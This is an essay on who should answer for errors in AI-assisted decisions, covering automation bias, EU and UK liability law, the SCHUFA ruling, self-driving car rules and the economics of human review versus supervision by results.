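In *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024), Ruschemeier and Hondrich examined the law's division of decisions into fully automated and human ones. The law relies on people to ensure the fairness and quality of human decisions. But if an official defers to a system because of automation bias, that human contribution is missing, even though the decision still counts as human. The division therefore fails to protect the people it was meant to protect.

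For example, a benefits agency's software might recommend refusing a claim, and a caseworker might confirm the refusal after a glance at the screen. Article 22 of the GDPR, the main European restriction on automated decisions, does not cover decision-support systems, according to *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, a University of Hagen project description. The claimant may then have neither the safeguards for automated decisions nor a caseworker's independent judgement.

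Officials may not defer as readily as this argument assumes. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) noted that until recently the evidence came from fields other than public administration, beginning with aviation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, provides more direct evidence. In three experiments, participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but they also followed advice selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. This challenges the claim that officials defer automatically, but it also raises doubts about whether they use the advice fairly.

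Lawyers can also object that a signature does not satisfy the law as easily as the argument suggests. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, warns that officials who defer to a system risk unlawfully fettering or delegating their discretion. A court could therefore examine whether the caseworker who confirmed a decision had actually exercised discretion.

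The claimant would still have difficulty proving what happened. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, because a person who deferred and a person who agreed after careful thought may leave the same record. They expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

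With the AI Act, European Union legislators have begun to take the problem seriously. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but the deployer controls the overseers' workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier, who study the Act, think it can be read as placing a duty on deployers too. They also see a considerable risk that providers will simply issue a warning.

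Audit has no equivalent legal division, but a file entry saying that a named person reviewed a contract serves a similar purpose. Ruschemeier and Hondrich's criticism would also apply to that entry, because the entry records that a review took place but doesn't show whether the junior used his own judgement.

Their project's poster, the University of Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, treats being able to verify output as the minimum requirement for human oversight. It lists how hard the output is to verify, how able users are to verify it and the conditions in which they work, and adds that these factors do not compensate for one another. If that is right, training cannot make up for a workload that leaves no time to open the contracts. The FRC's trade-off between testing, training and review is therefore sensible when the firm relies mainly on testing, but riskier when it relies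 on the junior to catch errors.

### What the regulators can answer

The regulators' best answer is that a partner who may have to explain a missed refund clause has a reason to ask the central team for its test results, demand a better tool or refuse to use the one she has. If nobody had to sign, the team would face less pressure from inside the firm, and a regulator would find it harder to identify anyone who had to explain the failure.

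The critics accept part of the case for human accountability. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. Green opposes dropping human oversight and leaving governments to depend on algorithms alone. Critics and supporters disagree mostly about what else must be in place before a person's signature provides much accountability.

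A motive to be careful helps only if the person has the power to act on it. A partner in a large firm can withhold her opinion until she gets the evidence she wants, but a junior who asks for more time may be told to finish by Friday. The claim that removing the signature would leave nobody accountable is a good reason to keep it, but not a reason against holding the central team or the provider accountable too.

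Some of this dispute can be tested. Firms can measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch, and they should repeat the test after reviewers have used the system for months. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. Researchers could test Elish's claim by comparing the causes investigators identify with the people employers and regulators punish. Testing Green's claim about legitimacy would require comparing agencies that must publish evidence for their oversight with similar agencies that need only appoint a reviewer.

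Measurements like these would not settle whether the arrangement is fair. It could be unjust to punish a reviewer for an error he had no real chance of catching, even if reviewers caught nearly every error. It might still be fair to make the partner explain the failure if reviewers caught very few, since she accepted the role, is paid for it and could have declined to sign.

The junior's position depends more on the details. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and plausibly links this form to negligence. That description fits a junior who had a free afternoon and could open the contract with one click. It is much harder to call him negligent if he had 300 contracts to clear that day, even though he could have opened the contract just as easily.

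A duty to explain is also easier to justify than a penalty. The "reasonable steps" standard in UK finance reflects this difference for senior managers, but a firm that wants to look decisive after a failure can still dismiss the reviewer.

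## The liability view: those who build and deploy the system should answer

Dismissing a reviewer leaves the tool unchanged, and his replacement will face the same errors. Supporters of the liability view therefore want whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply to bear the cost of the harm. Often this will be the provider or the deployer, not the person who clicked "accept". The view is about who pays, so someone who holds it can still want the audit partner to explain herself to a regulator.

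### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, by Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), contrasts his approach with Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The court has to make that comparison itself, after the accident, using whatever figures the parties supply. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that the court should ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party pays whether or not it was at fault, which lawyers call strict liability, so it has a reason to compare the costs before an accident happens.

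Suppose a wrong decision would cost a customer £100,000 and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is £5,000. The provider can cut the chance to 2% by spending £1,000 on testing. The reviewer can spend £1,000 worth of extra time, but this only cuts the chance to 4.5% because the errors are hard to spot in the output.

Suppose the law puts the whole loss on the reviewer's side (the deployer and its staff). Extra checking would cost them £1,000 and save £500, so they will sensibly not do it. The provider could prevent £3,000 of expected loss for £1,000, but it has no reason to, because the saving would go to someone else. If the provider were liable, it would spend the £1,000.

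| Arrangement | Spent on prevention | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's side liable, no deal with the provider | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Reviewer's side liable, and a rule forces the extra checking | £1,000 | £4,500 | £5,500 |
| Provider liable | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Reviewer's side liable, and it pays the provider to do the testing | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |

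Compulsory extra checking is the worst arrangement here, which should worry a regulator whose first response to a failure is to demand more review. But this result depends entirely on the figures. If the same £1,000 of the reviewer's time cut the risk to 1%, the reviewer's side could prevent the harm at the lowest cost and should keep the liability.

More than one party may also have a precaution worth taking. Suppose that, after the provider's testing, the deployer could spend £500 trying the tool on its own customers and halve the remaining chance to 1%. That would prevent another £1,000 of expected loss, but a deployer with no liability has no reason to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to conclude that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party the rule does not hold liable will tend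 to invest too little in doing so.

### When contracts and prices undo the difference

The last row of the table shows why some economists doubt that the choice of rule matters much. A liable deployer would gain £3,000 from testing that costs the provider £1,000, so the two can agree on a price in between. If the provider is liable, it can add £3,000 to its price to cover the testing and the remaining risk, and the deployer will be better off because it no longer faces £5,000 of expected liability. This argument, that the testing happens under either rule, comes from Ronald Coase and works if the parties can bargain easily, know the risks and can enforce what they agree.

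A large bank buying a credit model may come close to those conditions. It can test rival products, negotiate a warranty and sue if the provider breaches it. A small audit firm buying a feature inside its usual software probably can't. It has to accept standard terms, and it won't pay more for a carefully tested tool that looks the same in a demonstration as a carelessly tested one. Each customer may also hope that another will pay for an improvement that benefits them all.

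Bargaining also fails when the liable party could never pay the full loss. Suppose a sole practitioner has no insurance and only £20,000 to lose. Cutting the chance of error from 5% to 2% saves her an expected £600 (3% of £20,000), so she won't pay £1,000 for it even though it prevents £3,000 of expected harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes account of this problem by proposing that liability be allocated according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. It warns against relying on culpability alone, because those who design and operate an AI agent could then excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

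The person harmed is usually not a party to the contract. A patient can't negotiate with the maker of a scan-reading tool she has never heard of. If the law made neither the maker nor the hospital liable to her, the price of the tool would not reflect the risk to her.

### The European Union makes software a product

The largest shift of liability towards providers is in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, however the supplier delivers it, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

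A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output may not prove a defect. A tool that reads scans will miss some tumours even if it works as well as anyone could reasonably expect, so a patient whose tumour it missed might lose her case. But if she proves a defect, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by arguing that the radiologist also missed the tumour, because a third party's omission doesn't reduce its liability to the injured person. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law.

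Several other rules bear on human review:

- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice telling radiologists to check every result would not protect the provider by itself.
- Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A patient's lawyer could argue that a provider should expect tired reviewers and design for them.
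- A manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise from its updates, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the software remains within its control.
- A contract cannot limit liability to the injured person.

The directive also deals with part of Matthias's responsibility gap, the case where nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. But the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. How often developers of language models will succeed with this defence is unclear, because they can't predict each output but do know that the models produce false ones.

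The directive mostly does not cover deployers. It covers a hospital that develops a tool for its own use, or that substantially modifies someone else's tool and puts the modified version into service. Otherwise, a patient suing the hospital must rely on other national law, such as negligence.

The directive offers no compensation for many decisions supported by automation. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves count, so the directive does not compensate an investor who relied on misstated accounts, a borrower with an unaffordable loan, or a claimant whose benefits an agency wrongly refused.

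In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. People with such claims must rely on whatever help national law gives them.

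Colorado has chosen a different rule for discrimination. Under a 2026 state law described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, courts divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when an automated tool materially influenced an important decision. This exposes both to some liability, as Shavell's argument recommends. It also brings back the detailed inquiry into conduct that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare the courts.

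Member states had to put the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

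The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland has long excluded the defence for undiscoverable defects and will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A patient could therefore win a case in Finland that would fail in Germany.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) placed a different duty on the company that produces a credit score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It also said that the lenders, its customers, made the actual decisions.

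The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit scoring fell under Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. A German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Where a score plays such a determining role, the CJEU held, producing it is itself an automated decision. The agency then needs one of the legal grounds that Article 22 allows, such as a law that authorises the practice with suitable safeguards, and the person can ask the agency for meaningful information about the logic involved.

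The court reasoned that if only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the lender would have a duty it generally couldn't fulfil because it lacked the information. The ruling puts the duty on the agency, which has the information. This follows the same logic as the cheapest-preventer argument, although the duty is to explain and to have a legal ground, rather than to pay for a bad lending decision.

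It also qualifies the claim that Article 22 does not cover decision support. The benefits claimant whose caseworker confirmed a refusal after a glance at the screen could now argue that the software's recommendation was the real decision. She would have to show that caseworkers nearly always follow the software's recommendations, and the agency holds those statistics.

The ruling's reach depends on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, pointed out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice. If a lender weighed the score against payslips and often departed from it, the same score might only be advice. The credit agency's legal duties therefore depend on its customers' habits, which it may be unable to observe. An applicant may have stronger rights against the agency when the lender's staff are less careful.

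### Self-driving cars: relieving the user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in relieving the user of liability. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but isn't controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, for example if it speeds. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the driving, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. Accident victims claim first from the insurer under an earlier act from 2018.

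The vehicle can issue a transition demand, which gives the user a set period to take over. The user generally loses the immunity when that period ends. Users also lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the feature runs where it is not authorised. They remain responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it.

One provision deals with the kind of bad handover that Elish described in aviation. If something the vehicle did before the handover results in an offence after the user has taken over, the user is still protected, unless their own driving after the handover also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

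The user who is relieved of liability is also relieved of watching the road for the machine's mistakes, and only has to respond when prompted. An audit firm that wanted to excuse its junior on the same basis would have to stop asking him to review each classification, as in the FRC's lighter design. Drivers of cars with ordinary driver-assistance features don't get this immunity, because those cars are not authorised as self-driving.

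*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for failures in each layer of an agentic system. That may be true of office software, but British law at least sets out the roles for self-driving cars, though most of the regime has yet to operate. The government aims to implement the regime fully in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. In October 2026 the trade body techUK reported that Parliament still had to approve the safety principles, and that a further consultation was due around the turn of the year.

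### Providers do not control how people use their tools

A provider can object that it sells the same tool to careful and reckless deployers. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated* gives the example of a self-driving lorry that returns to its depot in winter with a sensor covered in dirt. Nobody checks the sensor before the lorry leaves again, and the lorry fails to detect another vehicle correctly. The maker could perhaps have designed the lorry not to drive in that condition, but the depot could have prevented the accident by cleaning the sensor.

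Deployers also know things about the setting in which they use a system that the provider can't. An audit firm knows that one client's lawyers write contracts in an unusual style. A lender knows that it has started marketing to self-employed people, whose income its tool may estimate badly. If the provider paid for every error whatever the deployer did, a deployer could save money by skipping its own tests, and careful deployers would bear part of the cost of the resulting errors through the provider's higher prices.

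This objection defeats a rule that puts all liability on the provider, but most versions of the liability view don't require such a rule. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge the developer by its design choices and let a user's intervening actions limit the developer's responsibility. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability fits best when the system works as a bounded tool and a defect in it causes the harm. When a person and a system plan together over a long task, the paper would have courts examine how they divided the work. A contract-reading system that misses refund clauses is close to a bounded tool, but an agent that helps plan the audit is not.

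Under the shared approach, the more carefully the law divides responsibility, the more a claimant has to spend on finding out who did what, and a person who has lost £5,000 may give up. The law can avoid this by holding each responsible party liable for the whole sum and leaving them to settle the shares between themselves, as the product liability directive does when more than one business is liable for the same damage.

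### Strict liability could keep out a better tool

A provider that pays for all the harm its tool causes may receive only part of the tool's benefit. If it can't charge enough to cover those payments, it will withdraw the tool. That is a good result if the tool does more harm than good, but people make mistakes too, and they may be liable for less of the harm they cause.

The provider in the earlier example adds £3,000 to its price for each decision. Suppose that staff working without the tool would cause £4,000 of expected harm per decision, but their victims have to prove negligence and recover only a quarter of their losses. The deployer then compares £3,000 for the tool with £1,000 for human error. Unless the tool saves more than £2,000 in labour, the deployer will stay with its staff, even though this causes more harm.

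The example shows how a strict rule for machines and a lenient one for people can push work towards the worse performer. Making firms pay for more of their employees' errors would also correct this, so the example doesn't prove that the provider's liability is too high. Whether that liability is too high depends partly on how the tool's error rate compares with that of unaided staff, which a court considering one failure may never learn.

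Legal certainty under the directive was expected to encourage the use of new technology, but the directive still makes concessions to developers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it doesn't treat an older product as defective merely because a better one has come onto the market. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can also agree not to recover compensation from that company, though the injured person can still claim from either.

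### The duty and the evidence are in different places

Under all of these rules, somebody has to establish what went wrong. In an article for IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argued that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Several companies may supply parts of one system. A deployer's records often contain an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards.

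Suppose a lender refuses a self-employed applicant in May because its tool estimated her income at £19,000. She complains in September. The lender still has her bank statements and the estimate, but the provider replaced the model in July. The lender can run the statements through the new version and get £31,000, which suggests a mistake but doesn't show how it happened or how many other applicants it affected.

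The provider has gaps in its knowledge too. It may still have the old model but not know whether a loan officer looked at the statements or whether the lender had changed a threshold. If liability is divided by relative fault, each side can blame the part of the process that the other can't document.

The problem is more acute with self-driving cars, because a user who claims the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The vehicle's data would normally settle this, but the user may have to get it from a company, possibly the same company that would be responsible if the user were not. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to this data as one of the most significant unresolved issues for insurers.

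The product liability directive has the most developed answer. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

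These aids are for people claiming compensation within the directive's narrow scope, so they don't help the lender answer its customer or its regulator. They also cover only evidence the defendant has, so a court can order a provider to compile existing records into a readable form but cannot recover a model version that nobody kept.

The rules on evidence also affect what companies choose to record. *Operational Agency* would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its system's own logs or assessments had identified. On its own, that rule would give developers a reason to log less. *Acting with AI* provides the necessary correction by arguing that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A company that fails to keep a record should do no better in court than one whose records show its mistake.

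Deployers can close some of the gap by contract, and Reed Smith advises businesses to check that their agreements give them the information they would need to defend a claim. A lender could require notice of every model change and access to old versions for as long as customers can complain. The sole practitioner who buys her audit tool on standard terms is unlikely to get either.

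## The delegation view: let the better performer decide and supervise by results

Supporters of delegation question whether a person needs to review every output of an automated system. They want a firm to compare the person, the machine and the two together on the same cases, and to let whichever causes the least harm through mistakes make the decisions. If that is the machine, people supervise it by checking its results.

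This principle can be a reason to reject a machine. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The new model did not consistently beat the bank's existing one in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on, so the bank kept the existing model.

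### Officials who doubt the human in the loop

In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about AI agents that trade in markets or shop and pay for people. A customer who asks an agent to refill her fridge gains little if she has to approve every item.

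This claim is about what is practicable. Breeden did not argue that review makes decisions worse, and she said only that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Seers went further in a Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, writing that the Bank had signalled a need for bespoke regulation. The change was probably more gradual, since Breeden had already told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), that the Bank was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review.

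The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 and published a summary in February 2026. Participants thought that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. These were the firms' opinions, not the Bank's, and the firms would save money if regulators accepted less review.

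Some officials have gone further than Breeden. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before generative AI.

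Process-level accountability changes what the accountable person has to explain. If the audit firm relies on reviewing each output, the junior must explain why he accepted a contract with a refund clause. If one person answers for the process, she must explain why the firm let the tool classify such contracts, what error rate the firm had measured and how quickly it noticed the fault. She can answer all of this without having seen the contract. The UK regime for senior managers already works roughly this way.

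This answers part of Elish's complaint that blame lands on the nearest person, but only if the process owner can change the tool's limits or stop it; otherwise the firm only shifts the blame to someone more senior.

Both institutions still see a role for human approval. The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance in October 2026, and CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The Board also says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person. Firms could follow this guidance and still delegate routine decisions, but not every decision that a machine makes well on average.

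### When reviewing every output adds errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. He can miss a wrong output, or he can overturn a correct one. If *f* is the share of correct outputs he wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all outputs that he puts right, and the right side is the share that he spoils.

Suppose the audit tool classifies 10,000 contracts and gets 1%, or 100, wrong. A junior who reviews the classifications quickly catches 20% of the errors, which removes 20. He also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct classifications, which adds 99. His review raises the number of errors from 100 to 179.

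Even an *f* of 1% adds many errors, because the junior applies it to 99 times as many contracts as contain errors. To break even, he would have to catch 99% of the tool's errors or wrongly reverse only about one in 500 of its correct results. With a tool that got 5% wrong, the same junior would have been slightly useful, removing 100 errors and adding 95. If a firm improves its tool but leaves the review unchanged, a review that used to reduce errors can therefore start to increase them.

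These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the real values of *d* and *f*. Experiments that compare people, machines and the two together can help to establish them. A firm can also measure its own values by planting errors to estimate *d* and carefully rechecking a sample of the reviewer's reversals to help estimate *f*. A junior who accepts everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so his review does no direct damage to the output, but the firm still pays his wages.

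The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. In the example, leaving aside the cost of the junior's time, review saves money if catching an error saves at least about five times what a wrongful reversal costs (99 divided by 20). That is quite likely in an audit, because a missed refund clause may misstate revenue, whereas sending an ordinary contract for closer work wastes an hour. If a caught error saves £2,000 and a wrongful reversal costs £100, the junior saves the firm £40,000 and costs it £9,900. But at five minutes a contract he also spends 833 hours, which at £40 an hour costs about £33,300, so the firm loses roughly £3,200 overall.

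The direction of a reversal matters too. Wrongly moving a contract from "ordinary" to "needs closer work" does little harm, but if the junior wrongly moves one the other way, he can hide a real risk. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a tumour that the software has marked does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary second scan. A firm could let reviewers escalate freely and require a second opinion before they clear anything the tool has flagged.

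Defenders of review can fairly object that the arithmetic assumes nobody checks the reviewer. The junior disagrees with the tool on only 119 contracts, which a senior could recheck, or the firm could limit review to contracts the tool marks as doubtful. For the first option, the table assumes that the senior spends half an hour on each reversal and is right 90% of the time. For the second, it assumes that 60 of the 100 errors are among the 500 most doubtful contracts, and that a junior who spends half an hour on each contract catches 60% of those errors while still overturning 1% of the correct classifications.

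| Arrangement | Contracts wrong at the end | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 |
| Quick review of all 10,000 | 179 | 833 |
| Quick review, and a senior rechecks the 119 reversals | 92 | 893 |
| Careful review of the 500 most doubtful | 68 | 250 |

With rechecking, the review does reduce errors, but only by eight, and it takes the firm nearly 900 hours. Carefully reviewing only the 500 contracts that the tool marks as uncertain removes more errors in less time, as long as those marks are a good predictor of its mistakes. If they predict mistakes no better than chance, the 500 will contain only about five errors, and the junior will catch three of them but overturn five correct classifications. These figures therefore count more against quickly reviewing every contract than against review in general.

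### How supervision by results works

Suppose the lender whose tool estimates income from bank statements wants to let the tool decide 5,000 loan applications a week. The lender first limits the tool to loans of up to £3,000 for applicants who supply six months of statements, and a loan officer handles the rest. The Financial Stability Board's draft lists comparable limits for AI agents, such as prohibited actions, human approval for transactions above a certain value and no direct access to payment systems.

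Each week an experienced officer then takes 200 of the tool's decisions at random, including refusals, and works out each applicant's income before seeing the tool's figure. The lender can check 200 cases this carefully, but not 5,000. This care matters because an officer who catches only a fifth of the errors will report an error rate a fifth of the true one.

The lender also tracks outcomes such as missed payments, complaints and successful appeals, and compares them with the outcomes of loans its officers decided themselves.

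The lender decides in advance what result will stop the tool. If the tool normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, the weekly sample should contain about two errors. If the lender stops the tool at six errors, chance alone would cause a false alarm about one week in sixty. If an update pushed the error rate to 5%, the sample would trigger a stop in the first full week about 94% of the time. Sampling is therefore good for catching a common-cause error but poor for correcting isolated ones, since at the normal rate the tool gets about 50 decisions wrong each week and the sample finds about two of them.

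Stopping an automated system can also do harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record the views of members from industry and academia, give the example of a kill switch that impedes payments across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board describes a more gradual approach, in which a system returns from autonomous to human operation in stages. Both approaches require people who can take over, so a lender that has dismissed most of its loan officers can't easily stop its tool, whatever its threshold for doing so.

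Weekly samples would also be far too slow for trading. The consortium's members discussed how agents may leave so little time for decisions that traditional escalation, and even kill switches, are hard to use. Some thought firms might need predefined circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses. Breeden raised the possibility of similar market-wide guardrails, because many firms' agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way. One firm's process owner could not see this from her own results.

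Finally, the lender names an owner for the process, who approves the limits, sees the samples and has the authority to stop the tool. The Financial Stability Board recommends that staff who did not design a system monitor it, and that firms document who is responsible at each stage. It adds that individuals and institutions remain ultimately accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

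Few UK financial firms delegate this much yet. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions to people, who made the decisions. The detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so they don't describe the whole sector.

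The survey also found that firms commonly used human approval and testing before deployment, but that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common afterward. This is a serious practical problem for the delegation view, because a firm that stops reviewing each output without building the monitoring has no safeguard left once the tool is running.

### Results that come late or never

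A borrower may take two years to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the tool. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If an audit misses a refund clause, the misstatement may go undiscovered, and the firm will count the audit as a success.

Supporters of delegation can answer that the firm needn't wait for the final outcome. The lender's weekly sample compares the tool with a careful officer's judgement, which is available at once. The lender might also approve a few borderline applicants whom the tool would refuse and see whether they repay, though it shouldn't do this for people it believes can't afford the loan. When too few outcomes are known, the Financial Stability Board suggests benchmarking, which means comparing one system's output with another's. It considers this most helpful if the second system uses different data or methods. Two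 tools built on the same language model may agree because they share a mistake.

These substitutes measure agreement with a good judge, not accuracy. If the careful officers tend to make the same mistakes as the tool, the sample won't reveal them. But reviewing every output has the same weakness, since a firm that can't recognise the right answer can't tell whether its reviewers are catching errors.

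Good past results can also go out of date. Agents' actions and capabilities may change, especially when they get new tools or prompts, according to the final guidance as reported in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The remedy is to retest after each change and tighten the limits until new results come in. But The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator found some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. A firm that buys its model may not know it needs to retest, because suppliers often introduce updates at short notice, as the consortium's members noted.

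### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints and appeals are easy to collect as evidence, but they miss the people least able to complain. A refused applicant may not know that the tool misread her income. She may be ill, speak little English or assume that the bank must be right. If she doesn't complain, the lender's figures leave out the error and make the tool look more accurate than it is.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose the tool gets 0.5% of decisions wrong for 95% of applicants and 10.5% wrong for the other 5%, who are paid irregularly and in cash. The overall error rate is 1%. A random sample of 200 will include about ten people from the smaller group and find roughly one error among them, too few for anyone to notice the pattern.

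The reply is that the lender should look for these errors instead of waiting for complaints. If it samples 100 decisions from the smaller group, it can expect to find ten or eleven errors. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), Lewis Silkin's summary of the FCA's examples of good practice, contains similar advice to test outcomes across different groups of customers, including vulnerable ones, and to monitor live outcomes. When the lender finds a fault, it should also reopen earlier decisions the fault may have affected, so that correction doesn't depend on who complained.

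Reviewing every decision might not have protected this applicant, because a reviewer who catches 20% of errors would miss hers four times out of five. Still, the lender has to think of irregular cash wages before it can sample for them, whereas a loan officer reading her statements might notice something that nobody had thought to measure. The lender also accepts a known number of wrong refusals in return for fewer mistakes overall, and the people refused did not agree to this. A simple appeal to a person with the power to change the decision would give them some protection, but only if the lender tells them about it when it refuses them.

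### When the law requires a person to decide

Canada's rule on high-risk federal systems and the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions apply no matter how accurate the machine is. An audit firm also can't let its tool sign the audit opinion.

Supporters of delegation can reply that such laws cover some decisions but not many others, nor most of the steps that lead up to a decision. A benefits agency could let software collect the documents and calculate the claimant's income, check a sample of that work, and reserve its caseworkers' time for making decisions. In the European Union, though, the SCHUFA ruling limits this option if the software's calculation effectively determines the decision.

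They can also argue that legislators should repeal a requirement that makes decisions worse. Whether they are right depends on the requirement's purpose. If its only purpose is accuracy, comparing *e* × *d* with (1 − *e*) × *f* is a fair test, once the harm from each kind of error is included. But a claimant may reasonably want somebody to hear her explanation and be free to make an exception, even if the software is right more often than the caseworker. Error rates can't show that she is mistaken to want this. The same measurements can also show how often the caseworker departs from the software's recommendation, and if he almost never does, she probably isn't getting the human decision that the law promised her.

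## Does being held accountable make people check the machine?

A caseworker who almost always follows the software's recommendation may have checked each one and agreed, or he may have stopped checking. Regulators expect accountability to keep him checking, because people who know they will have to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence first. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1980s, though seldom with automated systems. The results depend heavily on what people are held accountable for and to whom.

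### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), reports the best-known experiment with an automated aid. It was one of a series in which students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task in a related experiment with 80 students. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

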